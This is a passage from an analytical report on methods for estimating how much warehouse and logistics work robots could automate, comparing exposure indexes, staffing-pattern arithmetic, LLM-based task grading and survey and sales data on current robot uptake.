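Hand movers and hand packers aren't in the top 20, where most of the occupations involve operating a vehicle or heavy machine. This is probably because drivers need spatial orientation and depth perception, which have two of the three highest totals, whereas people who lift freight need strength and stamina, which have low totals because few of the 16 capabilities involve exerting force. Yet Stretch is good at lifting boxes for two shifts without tiring. If an estimator used this ranking to compare a warehouse's forklift drivers with its trailer unloaders,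 the result would depend a good deal on how the researchers divided up the list of capabilities.

The broad pattern is more secure, with job families that score high for robots tending to score low for language models. Transportation and material moving, which includes drivers, hand movers and airline pilots, averages 1.01 standard deviations above the mean for robots and 0.73 below it on an established index of exposure to language models. Of the 22 families, construction and extraction has the highest robot score, +1.12. Legal work has the second-lowest, −1.43, and ranks near the top for language models. The rank correlation between the two rankings is −0.93, where −1 would be an exact reversal.

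Part of that reversal follows from the method. Both indexes average over the same 52 abilities, so a job with more weight on physical abilities necessarily has less on verbal and mathematical ones. But the method doesn't explain all of it, because the workers' ratings from Mertens and colleagues, which are based on actual model answers, rank the job families much as the language-model index does, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

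Sartor and colleagues also tested how much their list of capabilities contributes. They replaced all the totals with a crude rule that gives 1 to each of O*NET's 19 physical and psychomotor abilities and 0 to the other 33. The resulting ranking of occupations correlated at 0.93 with the original. Most of the ranking therefore comes from O*NET's description of which jobs are physical, and little from robotics. Airline pilots and air traffic controllers do better under the full method, and dancers and fitness trainers do worse.

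Removing any one capability also changes very little. Removing physical collaboration with people has the largest single effect, moving the average occupation by 2.5 percentile points. Removing all four manipulation capabilities moves it by 11.6 points and pushes 36% of the most exposed tenth of occupations out of that group. But the index adds capabilities up, so unlike McKinsey's 2017 method, it can't represent a task that needs several at once.

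The scores rank trucking second and warehousing 20th among 250 industries, but they don't measure how much of either could be automated. Sartor and colleagues describe them as an upper bound on where physical automation could affect work. That is reasonable for which jobs the technology might reach, since the method assumes that robots have all 16 capabilities. But the scores can't put an upper bound on hours, because a value such as +1.01 isn't in units of work. Estimating the percentage of work that could be automated requires a method that scores tasks.

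### Grading tasks by the setting a robot needs

Anthropic's study, by Russell Legate-Yang and Maxim Massenkoff, covers about 19,000 O*NET tasks in some 900 occupations. They had Claude sort the physical tasks by whether robots demonstrated today could do them, and in what surroundings. They then weighted each task by the time workers spend on it and the number of people in the job to estimate each category's share of US working hours.

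| Grade | What robots can do | Share of all working hours | Share of physical working hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | They can't do the task | 12% | 26% |
| E1 | They can do it only in a space built for robots | 23% | 50% |
| E2 | They can do it in a structured human workplace | 10% | 22% |
| E3 | They can do it in an unstructured setting | 1% | 2% |

In Eloundou and colleagues' guide for language models, E1 is the strongest grade, but here it is the weakest grade above zero.

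The four shares of all hours add up to 46%, which is the physical part of US work. 최 (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, a report for the Korean news site iNews24, gives the same total. The headline figure counts every grade except E0:

(23 + 10 + 1) / 46 = 34 / 46 = 74%.

Without E1, the calculation is (10 + 1) / 46, or 24%. Two-thirds of the work that robots can do, 23 hours in every 34, is feasible only in a place designed around them. If robots must cope with an unstructured setting, they can do just 2% of physical work. The machines and grades are the same in every case, so the difference between 74% and 24% comes from what the estimator assumes about the building.

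That assumption holds for some warehouses and not others. The Korean report's examples are a factory assembly line for a space built for robots (E1), a warehouse for a reasonably orderly workplace (E2), and a road for an unpredictable one (E3). But one warehouse can contain several of these settings. A storage area where robots carry the shelves and follow barcodes on the floor is E1. A packing area where people and carts come and go is closer to E2, and an outdoor yard in bad weather may be closer to E3. Someone planning a new distribution centre can fairly count the E1 tasks, but someone assessing an existing building has to leave them out or assume that the owner will rebuild part of it.

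Two jobs with the same average grade can differ in how much of the work robots could do. Anthropic's index scores each occupation from 0 to 3, giving more weight to tasks that take more time. If each grade counts as its number, a job made up entirely of E1 tasks scores 1, and so does a job with a third of its time spent on E3 tasks and the rest on E0 tasks. Robots could do all of the first job in a purpose-built space, but only a third of the second. An estimate of technical feasibility should therefore use the share of time in each grade, and use the average only for ranking.

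Anthropic finds driving and warehouse jobs highly exposed to robots that are available now. Nursing and general repair jobs are not, because robots can do little of that work even in highly controlled surroundings. For packing work, the share of tasks that robots can do reaches 97%, according to 최. Frey and Osborne's 0.38 for hand packers is a probability for the whole occupation, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Progress in robotics explains some of the difference, as does the decision to count tasks that robots can do only in spaces designed for them.

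Scoring tasks can also mislead when one O*NET statement covers several actions, as with the hand mover's task of moving freight. Grading that statement E1 would count all the hours spent on it as work robots can do, even if they can do only some of the actions. In a sector where a few such statements cover much of the working day, splitting them before scoring could noticeably change the result.

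### Comparing the scores with each other and with the past

The two methods agree fairly well. Sartor and colleagues compared their scores with Anthropic's for all 774 occupations and found a rank correlation of 0.78, or 0.87 across job families. They also compared both sets of scores with Michael Webb's older index, which measures how much the wording of robot patents overlaps with O*NET's task descriptions. Webb's index correlates at 0.79 with their scores and 0.70 with Anthropic's for the 332 occupations that every measure covers.

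The disagreements fit what each method measures. Dentists, oral surgeons and optometrists score high in the abilities method and near zero in Anthropic's. Their jobs require abilities that relate closely to robot capabilities, but no robot has been shown to do the work. Bank tellers and casino cashiers score higher in Anthropic's method because machines that handle cash already exist.

This agreement is weaker support than it looks. Both studies take their job descriptions from O*NET and score them with a language model. The correlation also covers the whole economy, so it partly reflects telling truck drivers from sociology lecturers, which the crude physical-or-not rule does almost as well. Nearly everyone in a warehouse does physical work, and comparing pickers, packers and forklift drivers is harder. Two indexes could have a correlation of 0.78 overall and still disagree about those three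 jobs.

Anthropic reports that over the past 50 years, wages and employment declined more in jobs more exposed to robots than in other jobs. We would expect this if the scores identify work that machines have been taking over. The 50-year period is also a far longer test than the five years Coelli and Borland had for Frey and Osborne's probabilities.

There are two reasons for caution about the cause. First, workers in exposed jobs are more likely to be male, less educated and lower paid, and other things, such as import competition and the decline of unions, have also hurt the pay of less-educated men in the United States. It would help to adjust for how routine each job was, as Coelli and Borland did. Second, Anthropic's own finding is that robots are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robots are still that expensive, they can hardly have caused most of a decline that began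 in the 1970s. Simpler machines, such as conveyors, may have caused more of it.

The study also estimates the past pace of progress. In an average year, about 2% of the physical work that was still beyond robots came within their reach. If 26% of physical work is out of reach today, roughly 70% would have been out of reach in the mid-1970s at that rate, assuming the same mix of work. In another ten years, the share would fall to about 21%. Recent progress in AI could make robots improve faster, so the past rate is best treated as a baseline. That rate also covers only the boundary between E0 and the other grades. A warehouse operator may care more about how quickly tasks move from E1 to E2, because that determines whether the robot needs a new building.

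### Whether a language model can do the scoring

Both studies depend on a language model's judgement. Sartor and colleagues checked theirs in three ways. One was to compare the ratings from the four viewpoints, which correlated at 0.94 to 0.95 with one another across the 832 pairs. The occupation scores built from those ratings correlated above 0.998. But all four sets came from the same model, and changing its persona may not change its judgement much.

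Using a different model is a better test. Qwen3-14B, a model from Alibaba, answered the same prompts, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with GPT-OSS's. The occupation scores correlated more closely, at 0.98, because disagreements about single pairs largely cancel out in an average over 52 abilities. Qwen rarely gave a 4, while GPT-OSS rarely gave a 3, and Qwen's average rating was 1.23, compared with 1.05 for GPT-OSS.

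For the third check, seven people rated 50 of the pairs without seeing the model's scores. Their average ratings put the pairs in much the same order as the model's scores did, with a rank correlation of 0.81, but they rated 82% of the pairs as more closely related than the model did. For the seven pairs that the model had rated 3 or more, people's ratings were lower than the model's by 0.47 points on average. Seven raters are too few to settle the right level, but the result suggests that the order of the ratings is more dependable than their size.

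*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026), a much larger study, found the same problem in a neighbouring field. It tested how well language models judge whether AI-written answers to workplace tasks are good enough to use. The study compared 33 combinations of model, prompt and training with 4,501 ratings from workers with experience of the occupation. Workers used a nine-point scale, on which 7 or more meant the answer was acceptable without edits.

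Lyu and Thompson first took pairs of answers that a worker had rated differently and counted how often each judge ranked them in the same order as the worker, with half credit for a tie. Guessing would score 0.5. All 33 judges beat that, and the best of the broadly tested ones scored 0.658. This is a modest success, since a simple statistical model trained on other workers' ratings scored 0.643 using only which words an answer contained.

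Workers accepted 61.1% of the answers, while individual judges accepted between 3.0% and 97.9%. A judge can rank answers in the right order and still be wrong about how many are acceptable. Suppose a worker rates five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and a judge rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The worker would use three of the summaries and the judge would use none. A judge can also make this mistake when its average is nearly right. One judge's average was only 0.12 points above the workers', yet it accepted 78.4% of the answers because too many of its ratings were just above the cut-off.

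When Lyu and Thompson changed the prompt for one specially trained model to include examples and show several answers together, the model ordered individual answers better. But the correlation between its average rating for each occupation and the workers' average fell from 0.25 to 0.09. The workers' averages are unreliable, because each answer had only one rating and many occupations had few answers. Still, the drop appeared again in a separate set of tasks and workers. A study that ranks occupations should therefore check its model's ratings against people's at the level of occupations.

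These tests concerned written answers, so they don't show whether Claude is too generous or too strict about robots, but they do show which results such a bias would affect most. A ranking of jobs stays the same if the judge is equally generous to every job, but Anthropic's 74% figure depends on where Claude draws the line between E0 and E1. If a fifth of the hours graded E1 belonged in E0, the figure would fall to 64%. If a fifth of the E0 hours belonged in E1, it would rise to 79%. The 24% figure similarly depends on the line between E1 and E2, which is probably harder to draw because a judge has to imagine the workplace from a one-sentence description.

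Correcting the level requires human grades for the same tasks. When Lyu and Thompson adjusted their judges directly to predict whether workers would accept an answer, the error in the overall share fell to a tenth of a percentage point or less. But predicting the workers' average acceptance rate for every answer did about as well. Such a correction can fix the total without making the individual scores more informative, so a warehouse operator couldn't use it to find which tasks the model had scored wrongly.

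For a single sector, a small panel of robot engineers and warehouse supervisors could grade every task by hand, after splitting the statements that cover several actions. O*NET's 19,000 tasks average about 21 per occupation, so ten logistics occupations would have only around 200. The supervisors could fill in what the one-sentence descriptions leave out, such as how often cartons arrive crushed.

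## Turning job scores into a figure for a sector

A sector's figure is the average of its occupations' scores, weighted by how many people the sector employs in each occupation. The arithmetic is easy, but it is harder to find the right headcounts, match each one to the right score, and describe correctly what the result measures.

### From a staffing pattern to a sector figure

A staffing pattern lists the occupations in an industry and the number of people in each. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes these counts from a regular survey of employers. The estimator first has to choose the industry. "Transportation and warehousing" includes airlines, railways and bus companies, and "warehousing and storage" is only a small part of it. The survey leaves out the self-employed, so it misses truckers who own their vehicles. An estimate for everyone who works in a warehouse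 also needs a count of agency pickers from another source.

The next step is to match the scores to the headcounts by occupation code. The codes don't always match, because O*NET sometimes divides one official occupation into several and the government revises the codes every few years. Where O*NET divides an occupation, Sartor and colleagues average the scores of the parts.

The estimator then chooses whether to weight the job scores by people or by hours. Hours are better if the figure is meant to be a share of working time, especially where many people work part-time. Anyone using Anthropic's grades should calculate the figure twice, with and without the tasks that need a space built for robots.

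For their industry scores, Sartor and colleagues weight by people:

raw industry score = (S₁E₁ + S₂E₂ + … + SₙEₙ) / (E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₙ),

where each S is an occupation's standardised robot exposure and each E is the number of people the industry employs in it. They then standardise again, this time across 250 industries. If an industry had a raw score of 0.65, and the average were −0.20 and the standard deviation 0.50, its final score would be 1.7. This shows how far the industry is above the others. It would change if hospitals or banks hired differently, even if nothing changed in the industry itself.

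That average gives every industry equal weight, whatever its size. Schools and hospitals employ many people and score low, so 46% of workers are in industries more than half a standard deviation below the average, and only 18% are in industries that far above it.

### A worked example

Take an invented warehouse that employs 1,000 people.

| Occupation group | People | Score | People × score |
|---|---|---|---|
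| Hand movers and packers | 500 | 0.80 | 400 |
| Forklift and other truck operators | 200 | 0.90 | 180 |
| Clerks | 200 | 0.40 | 80 |
| Managers and mechanics | 100 | 0.10 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 670 |

The weighted average is 670 / 1,000, or 0.67. A plain average of the four scores would be only 0.55, because it would give 100 managers and mechanics as much influence as 500 movers and packers.

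The other common summary is the share of people whose occupation scores above a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.7, the movers, packers and truck operators all count, so the share is 700 out of 1,000, or 70%. This is close to the average only by coincidence.

Suppose the scorers look again at the movers and packers and lower their score from 0.80 to 0.69. The average becomes

(345 + 180 + 80 + 10) / 1,000 = 0.615,

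a drop of less than six percentage points. The share above 0.7 falls from 70% to 20%, because all 500 movers and packers are now just below the cut-off.

Logistics is especially prone to such jumps because most of its workers are in a few occupations. The delivery drivers whom Frey and Osborne scored at 0.69 are a real example. If a plausible scoring error could move one of the largest occupations across the cut-off, the estimator should give the share at several cut-offs or use the average score instead.

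The meaning of the average depends on what the scores measure. If they are shares of working hours, 0.67 means that machines could do 67% of the warehouse's hours, provided everyone works the same number of hours. If the movers and packers average 25 hours a week and everyone else 40, weighting the scores by hours gives 0.64. If the scores are probabilities like Frey and Osborne's, 0.67 is the expected share of people in occupations that machines could take over completely. The actual share could be very different, since the method treats each occupation as either automatable or not.

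### What the published figures count

Published figures for the sector differ in what they count and whom they cover. The McKinsey article that ranked transportation and warehousing third among sectors gives only the rank. Post & Parcel's *McKinsey*, a news report on the consultancy's 2017 study, gives percentages: 73% for accommodation and food services, 60% for manufacturing, 58% for agriculture and 57% for transportation and warehousing. That puts the sector fourth, and slides from McKinsey (2024) list the top sectors in the same order. Only one percentage point separates third place from fourth, so the difference in rank hardly matters. The 13-point lead of accommodation and food services over manufacturing is more informative, but a ranking doesn't show it.

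McKinsey's method weights activities by time, so the 57% is the estimated share of the whole sector's working hours that could technically be automated. An individual warehouse could be well above or below it. Yee and colleagues also gave a figure of 57% in 2025, but theirs is for all US work.

The highest of the well-known figures comes from *Technology at Work v3.0*, a 2017 report on online shopping by the bank Citi and the Oxford Martin School, a research institute. In it, Wilkie, Frey and colleagues wrote that 80% of jobs in transportation, warehousing and logistics are susceptible to automation. They combined Frey and Osborne's probabilities with 2015 employment data, counted as full-time equivalents, from the American Community Survey, a government survey of households. The 80% is the share of employment in jobs above the high-risk cut-off, not an average of their probabilities.

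It also describes a group of occupations rather than an industry. In the body of their report, Wilkie and colleagues give the figure as over 80% of employment "within the transportation and material moving occupations". This group includes bus drivers, as well as hand movers in factories and shops, but leaves out the clerks, mechanics and managers at logistics companies. However, the chart's title calls the figure a share of industry employment, and a summary by the Oxford Martin School (2017) applies it to "retail transportation, warehousing, and logistics".

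In the invented warehouse, the movers, packers and truck operators belong to the transportation and material moving group, and the other 300 employees don't. With the original scores, everyone in the group is above 0.7, but only 70% of the people in the warehouse are. A real logistics company's high-risk share may be below 80% if it employs many people in lower-scoring office or maintenance jobs. It could also be above 80%, because Frey and Osborne gave some office jobs, such as shipping clerk, very high probabilities.

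Wilkie and colleagues also put the high-risk transport and material moving jobs at 5.1% of all US employment, or about 7.5 million jobs. Multiplying employment in the transportation and warehousing industry by 80% would give a different number and count different people.

Sartor and colleagues rank truck transportation second, couriers and express delivery 15th, and warehousing and storage 20th. Support activities for rail, road and water transport come 16th, 17th and 19th. Trucking probably ranks above warehousing because drivers score higher than hand movers under this method.

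Logging ranks first, although a forest is very different from a space built for robots. The ranking is useful for deciding which industries to study, but it doesn't show that a larger share of work is feasible to automate in trucking than in warehousing.

### Estimates for 124 countries

The figures above either describe the United States or rely on its data. Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, had a language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, grade 18,797 O*NET tasks separately for each of 124 countries. The prompt named the country and asked about typical workplaces there around 2026, excluding isolated pilots and leading firms. The grades are:

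- 0: there is no credible way to automate the task.
- 1: technology may help but doesn't materially reduce the human work.
- 2: technology could take over a meaningful part of the task.
- 3: technology could take over a large part or most of it.

A task counts as exposed if its grade is 2 or 3. The table gives the average share of exposed tasks for countries in each World Bank income group.

| Industry division | Low income | Lower-middle | Upper-middle | High income |
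|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehousing and transport support | 16% | 38% | 58% | 70% |
| Post and couriers | 26% | 55% | 79% | 92% |
| Water transport | 19% | 41% | 54% | 61% |
| Air transport | 27% | 51% | 66% | 72% |

In high-income countries, warehousing is about level with retail (71%) and well below wholesale trade (88%), while post and couriers have one of the highest shares of any division. Warehousing therefore ranks lower in the Atlas than the sector does in McKinsey's ranking, partly because the Atlas includes software that automates office work.

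The prompt required the technology to be cheap enough for typical employers to use, so the 70% excludes tasks that are technically feasible to automate but too expensive. But it counts a task in full even if technology could take over only part of it, so it can overstate how much of the work could be automated. If all the exposed warehouse tasks had a grade of 2, and technology could do a third of the work in each, a 70% exposed share would mean that technology could do only about 23% of the work.

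Garg and colleagues also built their industry figures without a staffing pattern. They used text similarity to propose links between tasks and narrow classes of industry, then used a language model to reject links where the task wasn't a real part of the activity. This left 12,294 of the 18,968 links. They averaged the task scores within each class and weighted all classes in a division equally because they had no reliable data on class sizes.

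Equal weighting matters for the warehousing row because warehousing and storage is only one of six classes in that division of the international classification. The others include cargo handling and services such as running airports and toll roads. If the data include all six, warehousing gets a sixth of the weight however many people it employs. A division figure of 70% could then come from 80% in warehousing and 68% in each of the other five classes, or from 60% in warehousing and 72% in each of the others.

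Some outside evidence supports the differences between countries. Garg and colleagues used their scores to predict how advanced firms' technology is in a World Bank survey, predicting each country from the data for the others. Country-specific scores predicted this better than fixed industry scores in 11 of 12 countries, and their overall error was 12.6% lower. The survey doesn't test the warehousing figures.

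The table gives good reason to expect less feasible automation in poorer countries, but its percentages are less certain, and a planner shouldn't treat 70% as a measurement. When a second language model graded the same tasks, its grades matched the originals on whether a task was exposed in only 75.1% of cases, although 95.0% were within one step of the original grade.

### Errors and how to spot them

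Mismatched occupation codes can change a sector figure without producing a visible error. Sartor and colleagues found that 92 of the 774 codes in an older index of AI exposure no longer existed in O*NET, so they compared the two indexes on the remaining 682. Dropping unmatched occupations is reasonable when comparing rankings, but it can distort an industry average. If the truck operators' code failed to match in the invented warehouse, the average for the other 800 people would be 490 / 800, or 0.61 instead of 0.67. An estimator can detect the problem by checking whether the headcounts used in the calculation add up to less than the industry's published employment. The estimator should then report the matched share, here 80%, and find the largest missing occupations by hand.

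Old staffing data are harder to notice because a recent source may still use old headcounts. Sartor and colleagues' county scores, published in 2026, use employment data from 2019. The 80% from Citi and the Oxford Martin School reflects the workforce of 2015. The year of the employment data is worth checking separately from the year of the scores, particularly for warehouses that have since expanded into online orders.

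Automation changes the staffing pattern. Suppose the invented warehouse installs robots and replaces 100 of its movers with 100 mechanics. The average falls from 0.67 to 0.60 because the staffing pattern covers only the work that people still do, even though no machine has become less capable.

This affects the uptake gap too. Suppose machines already do 20% of a warehouse's work, and could do 67% of the hours that people still work. The technically feasible share of all the work is then

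20% + 0.67 × 80% = 73.6%,

and the uptake gap is 73.6% minus 20%, or 53.6 percentage points. Subtracting 20% from 67% would give 47 points, which is too low because the two percentages have different denominators.

US scores become less reliable the more a country's conditions differ from those in the US. Garg and colleagues compared each task's grade in other countries with its US grade. In low-income countries, 43.2% of all grades were for tasks exposed under US conditions but not under local ones, compared with 6.7% in high-income countries. Heavy-truck drivers have an average grade of 1.86 in high-income countries and 0.62 in low-income ones. The order of occupations also changes, so scaling all the US scores down by the same factor wouldn't fix the problem. The median rank correlation with the US order is 0.95 in high-income countries and 0.76 in low-income ones.

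A sign of this error is an international comparison in which countries differ only in how many people they employ in each occupation. Even the Atlas only partly solves the problem, because it uses O*NET's descriptions for every country. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that these can miss local differences in what people do, especially in informal work. A porter who unloads loose sacks in a street market may have the same job title as someone who unloads cartons at a modern dock, but a robot like Stretch could help only with the cartons.

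Readers also sometimes mistake a ranking for a percentage. Warehousing ranks 20th of 250 industries in Sartor and colleagues' index, in the top 8%, but this doesn't mean that robots could do 92% of warehouse work. Negative scores or an average of zero show that an index is standardised and can't be read as a percentage. An index that runs from 0 to 100 is easier to mistake for one, so the reader has to check whether its makers counted tasks, hours or people, or rescaled a ranking.

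Finally, a national average can be badly wrong for a single site. McKinsey reports that some of the largest online-order warehouses need 2,000 to 3,000 full-time workers, about ten times as many as a traditional distribution centre. The mix of jobs also differs. Suppose a distribution centre that ships whole pallets has 30% movers and packers, 50% truck operators, 10% clerks, and 10% managers and mechanics. With the scores from the worked example, its average is 0.74. An online-order warehouse with 80% movers and packers, 5% truck operators, 5% clerks, and 10% managers and mechanics has almost the same average, 0.715.

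But the online warehouse's movers and packers spend much of their time picking single items from mixed stock, which is harder to automate than moving cartons. If their score at that site should be 0.40 instead of 0.80, the average falls to 0.395. Applying national scores to the site's staffing pattern would have missed most of the difference, because the national score for these workers was wrong for this building. A site estimate therefore needs local scores for at least the largest occupations, based on what people there handle and how long they spend on each task.

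## Measuring how much automation is in use

Estimating the uptake gap requires knowing how much work machines already do as well as how much they could do. Statistical offices ask firms whether they use robots, trade associations count the robots suppliers sell, and companies announce the size of their own fleets, but none of these figures is in working hours.

### Firms, sites, workers and work

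A hypothetical company has 20 warehouses, five of which have some automated equipment, whether a fleet of robots or a single conveyor. Those five sites do 40% of the company's work with 40% of its workers, and machines do 15% of the work there. A survey of firms would count the whole company as a user. Uptake would be 25% if measured by the share of sites with automation, 40% by the share of workers at those sites, and 6% by the share of work that machines do.

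The same thing happens in official data. In 2019, the US Census Bureau sent its Annual Business Survey to about 300,000 firms and asked how much they had used five technologies between 2016 and 2018. Acemoglu, Buffington and colleagues (2021), in *Technology and the Size and Composition of Workforce in U.S. Firms*, give these results for transportation and warehousing:

| Technology | Share of firms using it | Share of workers employed by those firms |
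|---|---|---|
| Robotics | 0.8% | 22.7% |
| Other automated equipment | 14.5% | 49.7% |

Robots look almost absent from the sector in the first column and fairly common in the second. Firm size accounts for the difference. Dividing each group's share of workers by its share of firms gives its average size relative to the sector's average firm:

- firms with robots: 22.7 / 0.8 = 28.4
- firms without robots: 77.3 / 99.2 = 0.78

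The average firm with robots was therefore about 36 times as large as the average firm without them.

The 22.7% includes every driver and clerk at a firm that used even one robot in one building. Robots did about 1% of the sector's work if they did 5% of the work at those firms, and about 4.5% if they did 20%. The 4.5% is probably an overestimate, because across all industries, fewer than one in five firms with robots described their use as high, and about half described it as low.

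The survey defined robots as automatically controlled, reprogrammable and multipurpose machines. *Automation and the Workforce* (Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) classes an automatic retrieval system for warehouses as "dedicated equipment", the second row of the table. A warehouse where cranes store and fetch every pallet could therefore truthfully report that it had no robots. The two rows can't be added because most firms with robots also have dedicated equipment.

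### How reliable the survey answers are

About 69% of firms responded to this part of the survey. Acemoglu and colleagues excluded firms that left a question blank or answered "don't know", and many of these were large and complex. The 22.7% figure could be much too high or much too low, because it is weighted by workers and a few very large employers can change it.

Some firms also contradicted themselves. Of those that had reported using robots in 2017, 46% said in the next survey that they had not used any between 2016 and 2018. Differences between the two questionnaires may explain part of this. Another likely reason is that someone like a financial analyst often filled in the form, and may not have known what equipment was on the warehouse floor.

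Estimates of how many companies use automated guided vehicles, which are driverless carts and forklifts, can be highly uncertain. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Use of business technologies by non-product innovating companies, by type* covers 4.4 million US companies that had not introduced new products. In 2020, 0.3% of them used such vehicles and 13.4% didn't know whether they did.

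More recent results are less useful for warehouses. *Census Bureau’s 2023 Annual Business Survey Provides Insight into Technology Adoption* (2025) reports that 9.5% of businesses using robots had more workers as a result and 8.1% had fewer, a difference that could be due to chance, but it gives no figures by sector. The U.S. Census Bureau has also collected counts of robots in operation at individual sites, but only for manufacturing plants.

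In the European Union, about one in five large companies used industrial robots in 2022, and one in ten used service robots, which do jobs such as transport and surveillance. Riso and Adascalitei (2024), of the EU agency Eurofound, take these figures in *Human–robot interaction* from a survey by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. In manufacturing, according to Eurofound, more than 16% of firms of all sizes surveyed used industrial robots and around 4% used service robots. Riso (2025), in *AI and robotics in the EU*, writes that the use of service robots stagnated between 2018 and 2022. Eurostat's survey leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, which make up more than three-quarters of US firms. European percentages would therefore look higher than American ones even if similar firms had the same equipment.

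Newer surveys tend to measure the use of AI instead of robots. *Transport & storage firms boost AI use by 11 points* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that 27.1% of UK transport and storage firms used AI in some part of their operations by spring 2026, up 11 percentage points since December. In the EU, the share of firms in the sector using AI was generally below 12% in 2025, according to data.europa.eu. A haulage company that uses a chatbot to write emails could count as an AI user in such surveys, while a warehouse full of older conveyors and cranes might not.

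The wording of the question can also change the result. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts AI use at 17% to 20% of all US firms between December 2025 and May 2026. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, but it then widened the question to any business function. Growth figures from the Federal Reserve (2026) imply a rate of roughly 10% under the earlier question, so much of the apparent jump probably comes from the new wording.

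### Did warehouses order 18,000 robots?

Warehouses in North America ordered almost 18,000 robots, worth about $1.2 billion, between January and June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Warehouses Buy Robots and Hire Workers at Once* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. The figures match those in *Robot Orders Increase in Q2 as Automation Demand Broadens Across Industries* (2026), a press release from the Association for Advancing Automation, the North American robotics trade group. The release reports 17,995 robots worth $1.166 billion, up 2.0% in units and 6.6% in value.

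But those orders came from all industries. The release breaks them down into carmakers, car-parts makers, electronics, life sciences, food and consumer goods, plastics, metals and "all other industries", with no separate category for warehouses. Automotive customers placed 44% of the second quarter's orders. PYMNTS read the faster growth in value as a sign that warehouses were buying more sophisticated robots, but a change in which industries were buying could also have caused it.

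The total probably also leaves out many of the robots that warehouses buy. The Robot Report's *Q2 2026 robotics demand increased across industries, reports A3* (2026) describes the figures as orders for industrial robots, which are mainly programmable arms. Many warehouse robots are instead vehicles that carry shelves, carts or pallets.

Warehousing and storage employed roughly 1.8 million people in the United States in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so even if all of the 17,995 robots had gone to warehouses, there would have been only about one for every 100 workers. PYMNTS also reports that job openings rose while companies were ordering robots. The rise in openings doesn't show that the robots created jobs, or even that employment grew, because employers also advertise jobs to replace people who leave. PYMNTS puts staff turnover above 5%, and replacing 5% of 1.8 million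 workers would mean filling 90,000 existing jobs.

### Robots sold, installed and rented

The International Federation of Robotics (2026), the industry's worldwide association, counts mobile robots separately. It reports that suppliers sold 117,000 transport and logistics robots in 2025, out of almost 250,000 service robots for professional use. The transport and logistics figure is the most relevant sales figure, but it is worldwide and includes robots that carry goods inside factories and other buildings.

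Comparing figures from different editions of the International Federation of Robotics' service robot report can give the wrong trend. *Sales of Service Robots up 30% Worldwide* put sales of transport and logistics robots at nearly 113,000 in 2023. A year later, *Service Robots See Global Growth Boom* gave 102,900 for 2024, which is 9% below the earlier figure, but called it a 14% increase. That increase implies sales of about 90,000 in 2023, so the federation must have revised its earlier figure or changed which suppliers it counted.

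The International Federation of Robotics' *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026) reports 38,000 industrial robot installations in the US in 2025, 13,500 of them in the automotive industry. The Association for Advancing Automation counted 36,766 robot orders across North America that year. The US figure is higher than the North American one, probably because the two associations cover different suppliers and because companies install robots some time after ordering them.

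The U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. Capital Expenditures in Robotic Equipment totaled $12,960 million in 2022* (2024) puts US companies' spending on robotic equipment in 2022 at almost $13 billion, or 1.1% of all their equipment spending. That total is nearly six times the $2.25 billion value of North American robot orders in 2025, partly because the Bureau includes service robots. But its survey covers only purchases that a company records as assets, so a warehouse that rents robots by the month may report nothing. This omission is growing, as robot rental in transport and logistics rose by 42% in 2024, according to the federation.

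None of these figures shows how many robots are working today. Estimating that number would require adding up several years of sales and subtracting machines that owners have scrapped or left idle. Even then, a robot that moves 50 pallets a day would count as much as one that moves 500.

### What managers tell industry surveys

Industry surveys cover warehouses specifically, but their results can be difficult to interpret. Robotics 24/7's *Study* (2023) reports that nearly two-thirds of more than 1,000 warehouse and logistics managers polled in the United States and Europe had implemented automation or were doing so. It also reports that 36.1% were deploying automation, 27% were considering it and 36.9% were not using it. Those shares add up to 100%, so the "nearly two-thirds" apparently includes managers who were only considering automation.

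In the same poll, 16.3% of respondents had successfully introduced automation in the previous two years and 30% had projects under way. The poll could therefore support an uptake figure of 16%, 36%, 46% or 63%, depending on the question. ProGlove, which commissioned the poll, sells wearable scanners for warehouse workers, so it has an interest in the conclusion that full automation doesn't suit everyone.

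Some surveys have very few respondents from the sector. Robotics 24/7's *More robots are coming to a warehouse near you* uses answers from nearly 200 readers of two trade magazines, of whom 10%, or about 20 people, worked in transport and warehousing.

### Amazon

Amazon has far more robots than any other warehouse operator. It had about 750,000 in 2023 and announced its millionth in mid-2025, when it had roughly two robots for every three employees. The International Federation of Robotics counted 8,927 professional service robots of all kinds sold in the Americas in 2023. Amazon builds many of its own robots, so sales figures probably miss most of its fleet. An estimate of US uptake based on sales could therefore be much too low, but one based on Amazon would greatly overstate uptake in the rest of the sector.

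Most of these machines do not operate independently. Many were developed from the Kiva robots and work in areas closed to people, where central software directs their movements. Proteus, which Amazon introduced in 2022 as its first fully autonomous mobile robot, can move carts around employees. It navigates on its own but does not pick items.

In October 2025, the New York Times reported on internal documents from Amazon's robotics team. The team expected automation to let the company avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027. By 2033, that number could exceed 600,000, even if Amazon sold twice as many products. The documents also included a long-term goal of automating 75% of operations. Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and reflected one team's views rather than its overall hiring strategy. It also said it planned to hire 250,000 people for the holiday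 season.

Amazon's headcount doesn't show how much the company has automated. It grew 1.3%, from about 1,556,000 employees at the end of 2024 to 1,576,000 a year later. But the reported plan was to avoid future hiring, which is compatible with a stable or slowly growing workforce. The totals also include office staff and employees outside the United States, and leave out contractors and agency workers. A better test would be how many items Amazon handles per hour of warehouse work, including agency hours, and how that changes as it adds robots.

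### How large the gap is

Although nobody has measured the uptake gap directly, it is possible to estimate its rough size. Let *u* be the share of all work that machines already do, and *f* the share of the remaining work that they could do. As in the earlier example of a partly automated warehouse, *f* has to be converted into a share of all the work, which gives

uptake gap = f × (1 − u).

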